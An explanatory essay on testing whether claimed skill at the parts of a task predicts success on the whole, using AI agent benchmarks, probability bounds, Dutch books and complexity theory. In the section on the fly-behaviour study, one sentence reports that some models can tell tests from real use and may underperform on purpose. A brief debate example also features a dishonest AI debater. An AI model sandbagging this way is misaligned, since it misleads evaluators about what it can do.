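# Checking Claimed Skill on the Parts of a Task Against Results on the Whole

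## What the check is and what it assumes

People who test a worker or a machine usually care whether it can do a large task, but they often test the smaller tasks that make it up, because those are quicker to set and easier to grade. If a system can do every part of a task and can put the parts together, it should be able to do the whole task. If it then fails the whole task, something in that description is wrong.

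Much of the recent evidence on this concerns language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as memory or a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as working with much less human supervision than a plain model needs.

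Suppose a company sells an agent for hospital paperwork. The job has ten stages, from opening the patient's record to filing the insurer's reply, and the company advertises the agent as reliable at each one. A hospital buys it and finds that it rarely completes a request.

The example is close to a real case. For *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) built imitations of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax portal, and gave agents 135 jobs designed with hospital administrators. The jobs contain 1,698 separately checked parts, about a dozen each, and an agent gets credit for a job only if it passes every part. The highest success rate on the parts was 82.8%, while the highest on whole jobs, from a different agent, was 36.3%.

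An agent that misses one part in six will usually miss something in a job of twelve parts, so a careful reader of the part scores would have expected this gap. It becomes a concern when the agent is advertised as getting much more than 82.8% of parts right and most of the hospital's requests still fail.

### The form of the inference

Written out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The system can do every part of the task.
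2. The system can join the parts, meaning that it can choose them, order them and pass results from one to the next.
3. So the system should be able to do the whole.
4. It does not do the whole.

It follows that the claim about the parts is false, the claim about joining them is false, or the failure is not what it seems, but not which of these is true. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same problem in science a century ago. A prediction always rests on a group of assumptions, so its failure shows that the group contains an error, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases with opposite outcomes. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in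 1846 they found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

The word "can" may mean that a system has done something once or that it does it nearly every time. Only the second meaning supports much of a prediction about a long job. ICAR's *Composition and Division*, an entry from a French language-research laboratory, explains another ambiguity, which Aristotle noticed. A person who can carry the table and can carry the cupboard may be unable to carry both together. The claim about joining has to cover the combined load, but people who make it seldom say so.

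A task also does not come already divided into parts. *HealthAdminBench* counts moving a document from the hospital's records to the insurer's website as a part, and has 149 checks for such transfers. Another designer might have left the transfers unscored and treated them as joining the parts together. A lost attachment would then count against a different claim, though the agent had made the same mistake. So whoever runs the check needs to decide on the list of parts before seeing the result.

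### Five explanations of a mismatch

When the parts look good and the whole fails, there are five broad explanations:

- The part scores are inflated, because test items leaked into the training data or because the grading was lenient.
- The parts as tested differ from the parts as the system meets them inside the whole.
- The system lacks the skill of joining.
- Someone measured the whole badly, or the system never seriously attempted it.
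- The result is chance.

Only inflated scores convict the claim about the parts. Under any of the other explanations the system may be just as good at the parts, as tested, as its makers said it was. (A buyer may still feel cheated. Skill that holds up only on tidy test inputs is a good deal less than most advertisements imply.)

*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, gives inflated scores and unrealistic tests as reasons why AI tests fail to anticipate performance in the real world. Grading can be very lenient. One earlier science benchmark asked agents to count cells in images and accepted an average error of up to 30 cells, although some of the images held as few as nine. A program that found no cells in one of those images would be within the limit.

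That example comes from Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, and their experiment shows how one failure can have several explanations at once. They divided a real analysis of fruit-fly behaviour into seven stages, from tracking the flies in video to a statistical test of whether manipulating certain neurons with light changes the way the flies walk. Agents attempted each stage alone and then the entire analysis. No agent could do the tracking stage even alone, so the claim to do every part was false, and a failed final result was to be expected. It is more surprising that agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reliably passed the final statistical stage when they attempted it alone, yet no agent passed it in twelve full runs, which used agents built on two different models.

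Part of the reason is that the final stage became a different task in the full analysis, where the agent had to work from its own earlier results instead of the correct data it received when tested on that stage alone. When the researchers replaced all of the earlier results with correct ones, one agent passed the final stage in two of three attempts and the other in one of three. This suggests that bad inputs caused a large part of the problem, though three attempts are too few to determine the exact share.

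The agents also seem to have put less effort into the long task. They trained some of their models for less time and left out steps that they had always included when the stage stood alone. Nearly half of the files they submitted for two of the stages broke the required format and could not be graded, although the instructions were the same in both settings. These lapses are hard to classify. Horstmann and colleagues attribute them to difficulty in sustaining attention over long tasks, which would make them a failure of joining, but a defender of the agents could say that they never properly attempted those stages. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response, so a system may also hold back on purpose.

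People tend to blame poor joining first, usually with too little evidence. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, recorded 800 attempts by four models. In 574 of them the model reached an acceptable main decision, but in 173 of those 574 it left required work undone. The model might have failed to carry a result from one part to the next, or it could just as well have been unable to do the remaining work at all, which would not be a joining problem. The count alone is not enough to tell which. The 173 cases also come from only 19 tasks, so something particular to those tasks may be responsible.

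The measurement of the whole should be checked as carefully as the measurement of the parts. While checking their fly tasks, Horstmann and colleagues found bugs in the scientists' reference programs that peer review had not caught. A correct answer could have been marked wrong because it differed from a faulty reference.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check and the one people most often forget. If attempts are independent, a system that finishes a job half the time will still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, so a buyer who gives up after three attempts has learned little. Twelve straight failures are much harder to attribute to chance, because the same system would fail every attempt in only about one in four thousand sets of twelve.

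### The fallacies of composition and division

Careless versions of this reasoning are known fallacies. The fallacy of composition is transferring a property from the parts to the whole when it does not carry over, and the fallacy of division is the same mistake in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates both with an investigative team. Even if every member is an excellent researcher, the team may not be excellent, because the members may be unable to work together. An excellent team may also include essential people who run the office and are not excellent researchers.

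Some properties of parts carry over to the whole. A chair whose parts are all wooden is wooden, but a chair whose parts are all cheap may still be expensive because a famous designer put it together. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst conclude in *The fallacies of composition and division* that a property transfers only if it involves no comparison with a standard and does not depend on how the parts fit together. In one of their examples, edible ingredients do not make an edible meal until someone mixes them properly. Being able to do a job seems much more like being edible than being wooden, because it depends on how the stages fit together. Reliability also involves a standard, which may differ between a stage and the whole job.

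So the bare argument from parts to whole is invalid. A proper check states the missing premise, that the system can join the parts, and tests it separately. Stating the premise makes the argument valid, but only the test gives a reason to believe the premise. Even without it, good scores on the parts are a reason to expect more of the whole. Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, points out that arguments from parts to whole often have some inductive strength when they are deductively invalid.

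When the whole task has failed, the more tempting error is the fallacy of division, which is to assume that what is true of the whole must be true of its parts. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst mention an indecisive cabinet, whose ministers may all be decisive but want different things. Concluding from a failed ten-stage job that the system must be bad at one of the stages is the same mistake.

### Marcus against Alexander

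A public dispute in July 2025 shows how hard the accusation can be to pin down. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, announced the result of a $100 bet he had made with a commenter in 2022. Alexander had bet that AI would "master image compositionality" by June 2025. Compositionality is, roughly, the ability to understand or build wholes in terms of their parts. The bet used five descriptions of odd scenes, such as a library in stained glass where a raven carrying a key sits on a woman's shoulder. A model had ten tries at each scene, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for three of the five scenes.

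In June 2022, when the two men made the bet, the best model got none of the five pictures right. Most of its pictures had the right objects in the wrong relations. For example, the astronaut wore the lipstick meant for the fox. By the beginning of 2024, the score was two. In June 2025, a version of ChatGPT got all five, each on the first try, and the judge agreed that Alexander had won.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but objected to the conclusion Alexander drew from it. He wrote that success on a few prompts does not show mastery of compositionality in general, and that inferring otherwise is "a textbook example of the fallacy of composition." The prompts had also been public for three years, long enough to end up in training data. Within minutes, Marcus found new failures. He asked for a row of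 characters including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and got a person with two arms and a bear with two heads.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that his post had already dealt with all of this except the leaked prompts. That was fair, since the post includes a harder scene, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven, that the model still got wrong, and Alexander suggests there that the model was hitting something like the limits of human working memory. On the leaked prompts, he answered that the model also succeeds on others that are about as hard. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had tried altered versions of two examples Marcus complained about in 2022, and ChatGPT drew both correctly, though it made many errors on one of Marcus's newer examples. Trying fresh prompts is the right response to a suspected leak, but a handful of them provides only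 a little evidence.

Marcus was right that five prompts cannot establish mastery, and "master" was Alexander's own word. But going from some prompts to all prompts is a hasty generalization, not a fallacy of composition. Finocchiaro separates the two errors in David Hume's attack on the argument that the universe must have a designer. Hume objects first that only some parts of the universe resemble machines, and then that even if all of them did, the whole might not. The fallacy of composition would be to infer that a model able to draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick can also draw an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. The pictures from 2022 refute that inference. Marcus also predicted that failures of this kind would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, so his forecast has a year left to run.

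### When nobody can grade the whole

In all of these cases someone could mark the finished work right or wrong. Often nobody can, at least not yet. A forecast about next year can't be marked until then, but the forecaster's probabilities can already conflict with each other. If a forecaster gives two events a higher probability of both happening than the first has of happening at all, at least one of those probabilities is wrong. As with Duhem's physicist, the conflict doesn't show which one.

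A related difficulty arises when a claim is too long or too technical for any one judge to verify. A judge can break the claim into subclaims, check those, and accept the claim if they hold up. The judge is then inferring that the whole is sound because its parts are, with no independent result on the whole to expose a mistake. Unless someone also checks that the subclaims together establish the claim, the judge could accept a false claim even when every subclaim is true.

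## Probability: how badly the whole can go before the claims conflict

Suppose the company selling the hospital agent claims that the agent gets each of the ten stages right 95% of the time. A request succeeds only if all ten stages go right. If the success rate on whole requests is low enough, the hospital can call the claim false. The threshold depends on whether failures at different stages tend to fall on the same requests, which advertisers rarely mention.

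### The floor, the ceiling and the product rule

Suppose an agent handles 100 requests, each with ten stages, and fails on five requests at each stage. That makes 50 failures in total. The fewest requests succeed when those failures fall on 50 different requests, which leaves 50 that succeed. If any request has more than one failure, more than 50 succeed. So an agent that is 95% reliable at each of the ten stages must complete at least 50% of its requests, whatever the pattern of its errors, as long as nothing goes wrong in joining the stages.

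The same counting works for any number of parts. The chance that at least one part fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, because the sum counts a run with several failures several times. It follows that

chance that every part succeeds ≥ 1 − (sum of the parts' chances of failing),

with zero in place of the right-hand side if that is negative. This is the Fréchet bound, named after Maurice Fréchet, the French mathematician who derived it in 1935. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the case of two claims with a matchbox. The box is 1 unit long, and two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long, have to fit in it lengthwise. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if one claim is 90% likely and another is 80% likely, the chance that both are true must be at least 70%.

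If every stage is necessary, there is also a limit on how well the whole can do, because it can't succeed more often than its weakest stage. The hospital's agent succeeds at each stage 95% of the time, so its ceiling is 95%. It would reach that ceiling if all ten stages failed on the same five requests, perhaps because those five contain illegible scans. If an agent exceeds its ceiling, then either it can sometimes recover from a failed stage or the test of that stage was harder than the stage is in real requests.

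If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one stage doesn't change the chance of failure at the others, the success rates multiply (the product rule). Ten stages that each succeed 95% of the time would then all succeed about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of ten).

A true success rate of 45% on whole requests therefore contradicts the company's claims under any pattern of errors. A true rate of 55% contradicts them if the errors are independent, but the company could reply that its agent's failures at different stages tend to fall on different requests, and so spoil more requests than they would by chance. This could happen if an agent with a fixed amount of time did one stage carefully and then rushed another. But failures more commonly cluster on difficult requests, which would push the rate on whole requests above 60%. So a true rate of 55% would be a good reason to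 doubt the company's claims, but would not prove them wrong.

The bound also helps estimate how often joining fails, if joining is added to the sum as an eleventh possible failure. If the company is right about the ten stages and the true success rate on whole requests is 45%, joining must fail on at least 5% of requests. It could fail on as many as 55%, if every request with a failed stage is also one where joining fails. If all the failures are independent, joining fails on about 25%.

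Even a real contradiction can be slight. If the agent was right 94.5% of the time at each stage instead of 95%, the bound would fall to 45% and the conflict would disappear. However, 94.5% at each stage would produce 45% on the whole only if failures never coincided. If failures were independent, the rate at each stage would have to be about 92.3%.

The bound soon becomes useless as jobs get longer. With twenty stages at 95% each, the chances of failure add up to 100%, so the bound is zero and no result on the whole can contradict the claims without some assumption about how errors are related. The bound is also zero for a typical job in *HealthAdminBench*, even at the best agent's 82.8% on the parts. The product rule would give about 10% for a job of twelve parts. The best score on whole jobs is well above that, at 36.3%, probably because failures cluster on the longer and harder jobs.

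### Boole's patients and Adams and Levine's premises

The English mathematician George Boole had the idea before Fréchet. In *On the Theory of Probabilities* (1862), he pointed out that the probabilities of connected events have to satisfy equations and inequalities, which he called "conditions of possible experience." A set of figures that breaks them can't have come from actual observation. To find the conditions, Boole divided the events into mutually exclusive alternatives, gave each an unknown probability of at least zero, and worked out what this implied for the known figures.

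His example was a set of medical statistics. Two-fifths of patients with some disease have symptoms x and y, two-thirds have y and z, and four-fifths have z and x. Each figure looks reasonable by itself, but at least one must be wrong. Out of 150 patients, 100 would have y and z, and 120 would have z and x. Those two groups add up to 220, so they must share at least 70 patients, who have all three symptoms. At least 70 patients would therefore have x and y, but the first statistic allows only 60.

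Boole's point about observation means that if the hospital scores all ten stages and the final result on the same 100 requests, the counts can break the bound only if some request passes every stage and still fails. In that case, either the joining or the scoring went wrong. Other contradictions appear only when the rates come from different places, such as stage tests at the company and full requests at the hospital. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the bound for two attributes as a check on published counts, and remarks that it is "occasionally forgotten."

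Adams and Levine came to the same mathematics from logic. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion if its premises are true, but people are seldom certain of their premises. In 1975 Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, asked how much of that doubt can reach the conclusion. They define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false, and start from two theorems:

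- The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.
- If the argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can actually be as high as that sum, or 100% if the sum is greater.

In the hospital case, the premises are "stage one went right," "stage two went right" and so on, and the conclusion is "the request succeeded." The first theorem is then the Fréchet bound, and the second means that nobody can improve on that bound without knowing something about how the errors are related.

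The standard example of the worst case, which Edgington also uses, is a lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket is almost certain to lose, yet the conclusion that every ticket will lose is certainly false. Because only one ticket can win, the million tiny uncertainties never overlap, and they add up to 100%. With only a few premises, the total uncertainty is much smaller. In Edgington's example, a student who is 99% sure of each of two premises must be at least 98% sure of what follows from them.

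Adams and Levine were especially interested in arguments whose conclusions can still hold without one of their premises. They imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which everyone claims to be a Democrat and each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats could have a probability of zero. But the conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats is at least 80% probable, however the errors are related, because it is false only if at least 100 answers are wrong.

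Some jobs have the same kind of slack. If a hospital request could succeed despite any one failed stage, spoiling it would take two failures. The 50 failures in 100 requests could then spoil at most 25, and the lower bound on the success rate would rise from 50% to 75%. If errors were independent, the success rate would be about 91%. The check therefore has to begin with what the whole task requires. A tester who assumes that every stage is necessary will set the ceiling too low and may also set the floor too low.

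Adams and Levine also insist that independence is a factual assumption that logic can't supply. When three premises are each 90% probable and the conclusion needs only any two of them, the conclusion could be as much as 15% uncertain. If the errors are independent, its uncertainty is only 2.8%. The difference shows how much the reasoning depends on an assumption that people may not have stated or tested. The product rule depends on the same assumption.

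### Rates in isolation and rates inside the run

The rate at which all the stages succeed equals the first stage's success rate, times the second's success rate in runs where the first succeeded, times the third's in runs where the first two succeeded, and so on. This holds whether or not the stages are independent. The rates after the first are called conditional rates. A stage's success rate over all runs, regardless of what else happened in them, is its marginal rate.

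In the table, every stage has a marginal rate of 95%, but the conditional rates differ with the pattern of errors.

| Pattern of failures | Tenth stage's success when the first nine have gone well | Success on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same request | 90.9% | 50% |
| Independent | 95% | 60% |
| Always on the same requests | 100% | 95% |

In the top row, the first nine stages together fail on 45 requests, leaving 55, and the tenth stage fails on five of those. In the bottom row, every stage fails on the same five requests, so any request that passes the first stage succeeds.

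So the hospital should ask what the company's 95% refers to. If it is each stage's success rate over all requests, the company has promised only 50% on the whole task. If it is each stage's success rate when every earlier stage has succeeded, the company has promised 60%, and a true rate of 55% contradicts that claim even without assuming independence.

A test of one stage in isolation may measure neither of these. Testers usually provide correct inputs, which makes the test resemble the conditional case, but the requests may differ from those that reach the stage without an error in a full run. Suppose a task has ten stages, and the agent never fails on half of all requests but fails independently 10% of the time at each stage on the other half. Every stage will score 95% on a fair test with the usual mix of requests. But the requests that reach the tenth stage without an error are mostly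 easy ones, so the tenth stage succeeds on about 97% of them. The agent completes about 67% of whole requests, which is more than the product rule predicts.

Presentation can matter even more. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 250 pairs of maths problems, each from two different subjects, so that the second problem never required the answer to the first. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time on average when the prompt left out the first problem, and 57.2% when it included their answer to the first. These aren't clean conditional rates, because the instructions also differed between the two prompts and the second figure includes cases where the first answer was wrong. But if average scores can change by 21 points when the extra information is irrelevant, a tester can't assume that a rate measured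 in isolation will hold inside a longer job.

A long job may also make the parts compete for resources. When the models in these experiments solved both problems in one run, the two answers shared a limit of 10,240 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. When they solved the problems in separate stages, each answer had the full limit. The difference between the two results might therefore come only from running out of tokens rather than from joining the problems.

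The Fréchet bound holds however the errors are related, but only if each part's success rate is its rate within the whole job. If a stage succeeds 95% of the time on tidy inputs but 85% of the time on the agent's own earlier work, the correct rate for the bound is 85%.

### The repeated-attempt trap

Tests often allow several attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Rates from such tests don't multiply in the usual way, even when every error is independent.

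In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and it gets two attempts. If it tackles the problems separately, it has a 75% chance of solving each one at least once, and so a 56.25% chance of solving both. If a single attempt has to solve both, each attempt has a 25% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the two succeeds is 43.75%. The 12.5-point difference comes from cases in which one attempt solves only the first problem and the other solves only the second.

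When success is rare, the chance that at least one of K attempts solves both problems is only about 1/K of the product of the separate scores. With ten attempts, the product is about ten times too high.

Suppose the company's 95% meant that the hospital's agent gets each stage right within two independent attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt at a stage would be about 78%. With one attempt at each ten-stage request, the agent would complete about 8% of requests, or 15% if the hospital allowed two attempts at the whole request. A buyer who multiplied the company's figures would have expected 60%, even though each figure was accurate.

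An agent can avoid this problem if it can check each result, keep the good ones and redo only the stage that failed. With perfect checks, the hospital's agent would get back to 60%. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens when the checks are imperfect. Suppose a job has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts at each, the check rejects half of all results, and no more than two in every 10,000 accepted results are wrong. The agent then has at least a 95.6% chance of getting every step right. But if one accepted result in 100 could be wrong, the guaranteed chance would never exceed 37%, however many attempts the agent had. More attempts make the agent less likely to get stuck at a step, but they don't correct mistakes that the check has missed.

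### How many runs it takes

The rates so far have been true rates, the success rates over a very large number of requests, but the hospital sees only a sample. If it tries 20 requests and nine succeed, the observed rate is 45%, which is below the bound. But an agent whose true rate is exactly 50% will get nine or fewer successes in 20 about 41% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the agent's true rate is below the bound.

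To do better, the hospital has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of accusing an agent whose true rate is 50%, and ask for an 80% chance of catching one whose true rate is 45%. In statistical terms, this is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of runs is

[(1.645 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) ÷ 0.05]²,

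which comes to about 600. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and reflect the chosen risks. With only 20 runs, the hospital would need to see five successes or fewer before it could object at the 5% level, and an agent with a true rate of 45% does that badly only about 6% of the time.

The 0.05 in the denominator is the gap between the two rates, and because the result is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. Larger gaps take fewer runs to detect. If the agent's true rate were 25%, about two dozen would be enough. Telling 55% from the product rule's 60% takes about as many runs as telling 45% from 50%, and the result contradicts the claims only if the errors are independent.

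These figures also assume that the runs are independent. Six hundred attempts at the same five requests would show little about the rest of the hospital's work.

More importantly, the calculation treats the 95% at each stage as exact, when it also comes from a sample. If the company tested each stage 100 times, each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about two percentage points. The bound combines the errors from all ten estimates, so even if they are independent, its standard error is about seven points. Chance could then easily explain a gap of five points between the bound and the rate on the whole task, even if the hospital ran the agent a million times. To reduce the bound's standard error to one point, the company would need nearly 5,000 tests of each stage. It's usually a mistake to spend the whole budget on full runs and accept the part scores as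 given.

### Incoherent forecasts and certain losses

Forecasts can break the same bound before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 80%, event B a probability of 80%, and the two together a probability of 50%. By the Fréchet bound, the last figure should be at least 60%. Bruno de Finetti showed that if a forecaster is willing to bet at inconsistent probabilities like these, someone else can choose a set of bets that makes the forecaster lose money whatever happens.

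A ticket on an event pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely should regard 80 cents as a fair price for its ticket, whether buying or selling. A bettor sells the forecaster tickets on A and B for 80 cents each, and buys a ticket on "both" from the forecaster for 50 cents. The bettor then has $1.10 in hand before the outcome of either event is known.

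| What happens | Bettor pays out on A and B | Bettor collects on "both" | Bettor's final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Only one event | $1.00 | nothing | $0.10 |
| Neither event | nothing | nothing | $1.10 |

The bettor makes at least 10 cents whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. Forecasts are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states de Finetti's theorem that a finite set of forecasts is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

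The 10 cents equals the gap between the forecaster's 60% and the bound of 50%. The profit matches the gap in the hospital example too. Suppose the hospital's supplier kept its ten claims of 95% and also accepted that the next request had a 45% chance of success. A bettor could sell it a ticket on each stage for 95 cents and buy a ticket on the whole request for 45 cents, leaving the bettor with $9.05. If all ten stages succeed, the bettor pays out $10 and collects $1. If nine succeed, the bettor pays out $9 and collects nothing. If fewer succeed, the bettor pays out less. The net cost is never more than $9, so the bettor is guaranteed a profit of at least 5 cents, which is the gap between the bound of 50% and the stated 45%.

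If the supplier gave the whole request a 55% chance instead, the same bets would leave the bettor with only $8.95 and a possible loss of 5 cents. By de Finetti's theorem, no other set of bets would guarantee a profit either, because there is a pattern of errors that fits all eleven figures. The ceiling works the same way. If someone gives a whole request a 97% chance and one of its necessary stages 95%, a bettor can sell a ticket on the request, buy one on the stage and keep at least 2 cents.

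Andrews and Sarkar, who use guaranteed profit to score forecasts by language models, divide it by the number of tickets traded, so that a bettor can't make a forecaster look worse just by betting more. The highest guaranteed profit per ticket also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the forecast that changes most. In the example with A and B, the profit is 10 cents on three tickets, or about 3.3 cents each, and the forecaster could become coherent by lowering A and B to 76.7% and raising "both" to 53.3%. For the supplier, the profit is 5 cents on eleven tickets, so no figure would have to change by more than half a percentage point.

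A forecaster can avoid every Dutch book and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Forecasts can fail a test of coherence before the outcomes are known, but passing it is no evidence that any of them is accurate.

Checking ten stages against one whole takes a single subtraction. The check becomes much harder when many claims overlap in complicated ways. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that testing a whole set of forecasts for coherence is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Looking for contradictions within small groups of claims is much faster, but a set of forecasts can pass every such check and still be incoherent as a whole.

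## Computer science: when answering the parts means being able to solve the whole

For some problems in computer science, mathematicians have proved that correct answers to the parts can be turned into a solution of the whole by a short, fixed procedure that takes no skill to follow. If someone follows it properly and gets no solution, at least one of the answers was wrong. When the hospital's agent fails, by contrast, its supplier can always say that the stages were fine and something went wrong in joining them.

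### Finding a solution with yes-or-no questions

The standard example is satisfiability. A logical formula combines statements with "and", "or" and "not". It is satisfiable if there is some way of making each statement true or false that makes the whole formula true. Suppose a ward has three rules for tonight's rota:

- Ann or Ben works.
- If Ann works, Cal works.
- Ben and Cal don't both work.

The formula is (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C), where A means "Ann works", and likewise for B and C.

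Suppose a company sells a program that can supposedly always tell whether a formula is satisfiable. The program answers only yes or no, but a user can still get a rota from it by settling one nurse's assignment at a time.

| Question for the program | Correct answer | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formula satisfiable? | Yes | Continues |
| Is it still satisfiable if A is false? | Yes | Makes A false |
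| And if B is false too? | No | Makes B true |
| With A false and B true, can C be false? | Yes | Makes C false |

Ben works alone, and the user can check this against the three rules. A formula with 1,000 statements has more possible assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the same procedure needs only 1,001 questions.

This is a search-to-decision reduction, because it reduces finding a solution to deciding whether one exists. In *Notes on Complexity Theory*, Katz (2011) calls a problem with such a reduction self-reducible and proves that every NP-complete problem is self-reducible. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and they include many scheduling and routing problems.

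If the program wrongly answers "yes", the final check can expose the error. Suppose it answers that the formula is still satisfiable with both A and B false. The user then leaves both nurses off the rota, which breaks the first rule whatever the program answers about Cal.

The broken rule proves that some answer was false, but not which one. The user can narrow down the suspects by asking about both settings of each statement. *The Power of Self-Reducibility* (Hemaspaandra, 2019) explains that a formula is satisfiable exactly when it is satisfiable with its first statement true or with its first statement false. If the program answers "yes" for the formula and "no" for both settings, at least one of those three answers must be wrong. If no such conflict occurs, the "yes" answers lead to a formula with every statement settled, which anyone can evaluate. By asking about twice as many questions,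 the user can reduce the suspect answers from 1,001 to at most three.

### Factoring RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a number with 2,048 binary digits, published as a challenge to code-breakers. It is the product of two prime numbers, and RSA encryption depends on such primes being hard to find from their product.

For factoring, "Does this number have a prime factor below X?" is a much better question than "Does this number have any factors?" Hadzilacos (2025) points out in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* that the second question is useless as a part because a fast test answers it without revealing a factor.

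The smaller prime factor of 91 must be below its square root, which is about 9.5, so the eight candidates are the whole numbers from 2 to 9. We can find it by asking whether 91 has a prime factor below a given number. It has none below 6, so the factor is between 6 and 9. It has one below 8, so the factor is 6 or 7. It has none below 7, so the factor is 7, and dividing 91 by 7 gives 13. Three questions were enough because each one halved the number of remaining candidates.

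The smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 is below the number's square root, and so below 2 to the power of 1,024. Someone could find it by halving that range about 1,024 times, if they could say each time which half contains the factor. Nobody can check the individual answers, because nobody knows the factors, but a single division tests the final result. Because exactly one prime factor lies in the range, any wrong answer permanently excludes it. So if someone claims always to answer such questions correctly, one failure to factor RSA-2048 this way refutes the claim.

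Barnes and Christiano also use RSA-2048 in an example in *Debate update*, part of their work on debate between AI systems. A dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factors because it has none less than X and none greater than X. At least one of those claims must be false, but they say that an opponent who reliably knew which one to object to could factor the number.

The example isn't quite right as written, because the opponent can always pick out a false claim without factoring anything. One of the two primes is below the square root and the other is above it. If X is below the square root, the larger prime makes the second claim false, and if X is above it, the smaller prime makes the first claim false. The example works if the second claim covers only the numbers from X up to the square root. Then exactly one claim is false, and knowing which is the same as knowing whether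 there is a prime factor below X.

Nobody had publicly factored RSA-2048 by December 1, 2026, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). The record was an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports factoring it in September with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and gives both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 years of computing time on graphics processors. The monitoring site estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same general method.

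Weis didn't need the halving questions, but anyone who has the factors of RSA-896 can now answer every such question about it by comparing X with the smaller factor. For these numbers, being able to answer the parts is equivalent to being able to solve the whole.

### When the answers are only nearly always right

Few suppliers would promise that a system is always right, but one might promise that it is right 99.9% of the time. By the product rule, all 1,024 answers will then be right only about 36% of the time, so one failed attempt is weak evidence against that promise. The Fréchet bound doesn't help either, because 1,024 failure rates of 0.1% add up to more than 100%.

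If the errors are independent even when the user repeats a question, the user can ask each question three times and take the majority answer, which raises the chance of success to about 99.7%. Failure would then count heavily against the supplier.

Errors are a bigger problem if they all fall on the questions needed to find the factor. Suppose someone knows only the first ten of the smaller factor's 1,024 binary digits, which narrows the factor to about a thousandth of the range. If a tester chooses X at random from the whole range, it will rarely land in that thousandth, so this person will answer more than 99.9% of the questions correctly. But the halving procedure reaches that thousandth after ten questions, and the person can only guess the answers to the other 1,014. They have practically no chance of factoring the number, even though their score of 99.9% is genuine. A failure to factor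 therefore refutes the claim about the questions that the procedure uses, which may be very different from the questions on the supplier's test.

### Program checkers and self-testing

The factoring test works without an answer key because the final result is easy to verify. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed a more general way to test a program's answers. A program checker is a second program that can put further questions to the first one, and then accepts or rejects its answer on a particular input. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, state the two conditions that it has to meet:

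- If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts with a probability of at least two-thirds.
- If the program's answer on this input is wrong, the checker rejects with a probability of at least two-thirds.

Repeating the check makes a mistaken verdict as unlikely as the user wants. If the program is right on this input but wrong on another, the checker may accept or reject. Acceptance is therefore evidence only that the program's answer on this input is right. The checker also has to be efficient, since one that redid all the work would be of little use.

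Graph isomorphism is one problem that has a checker. Two networks of points and lines are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. If a program answers that two networks are isomorphic, the checker can find the relabelling point by point, much as the user found the rota. It attaches the same distinctive tag to one point in each network and asks the program whether the tagged networks are still isomorphic. If the answer is no, it tries a different point in the second network. Eventually the checker either has a complete relabelling, which it can verify line by line, or has found that the program's answers contradict each other.

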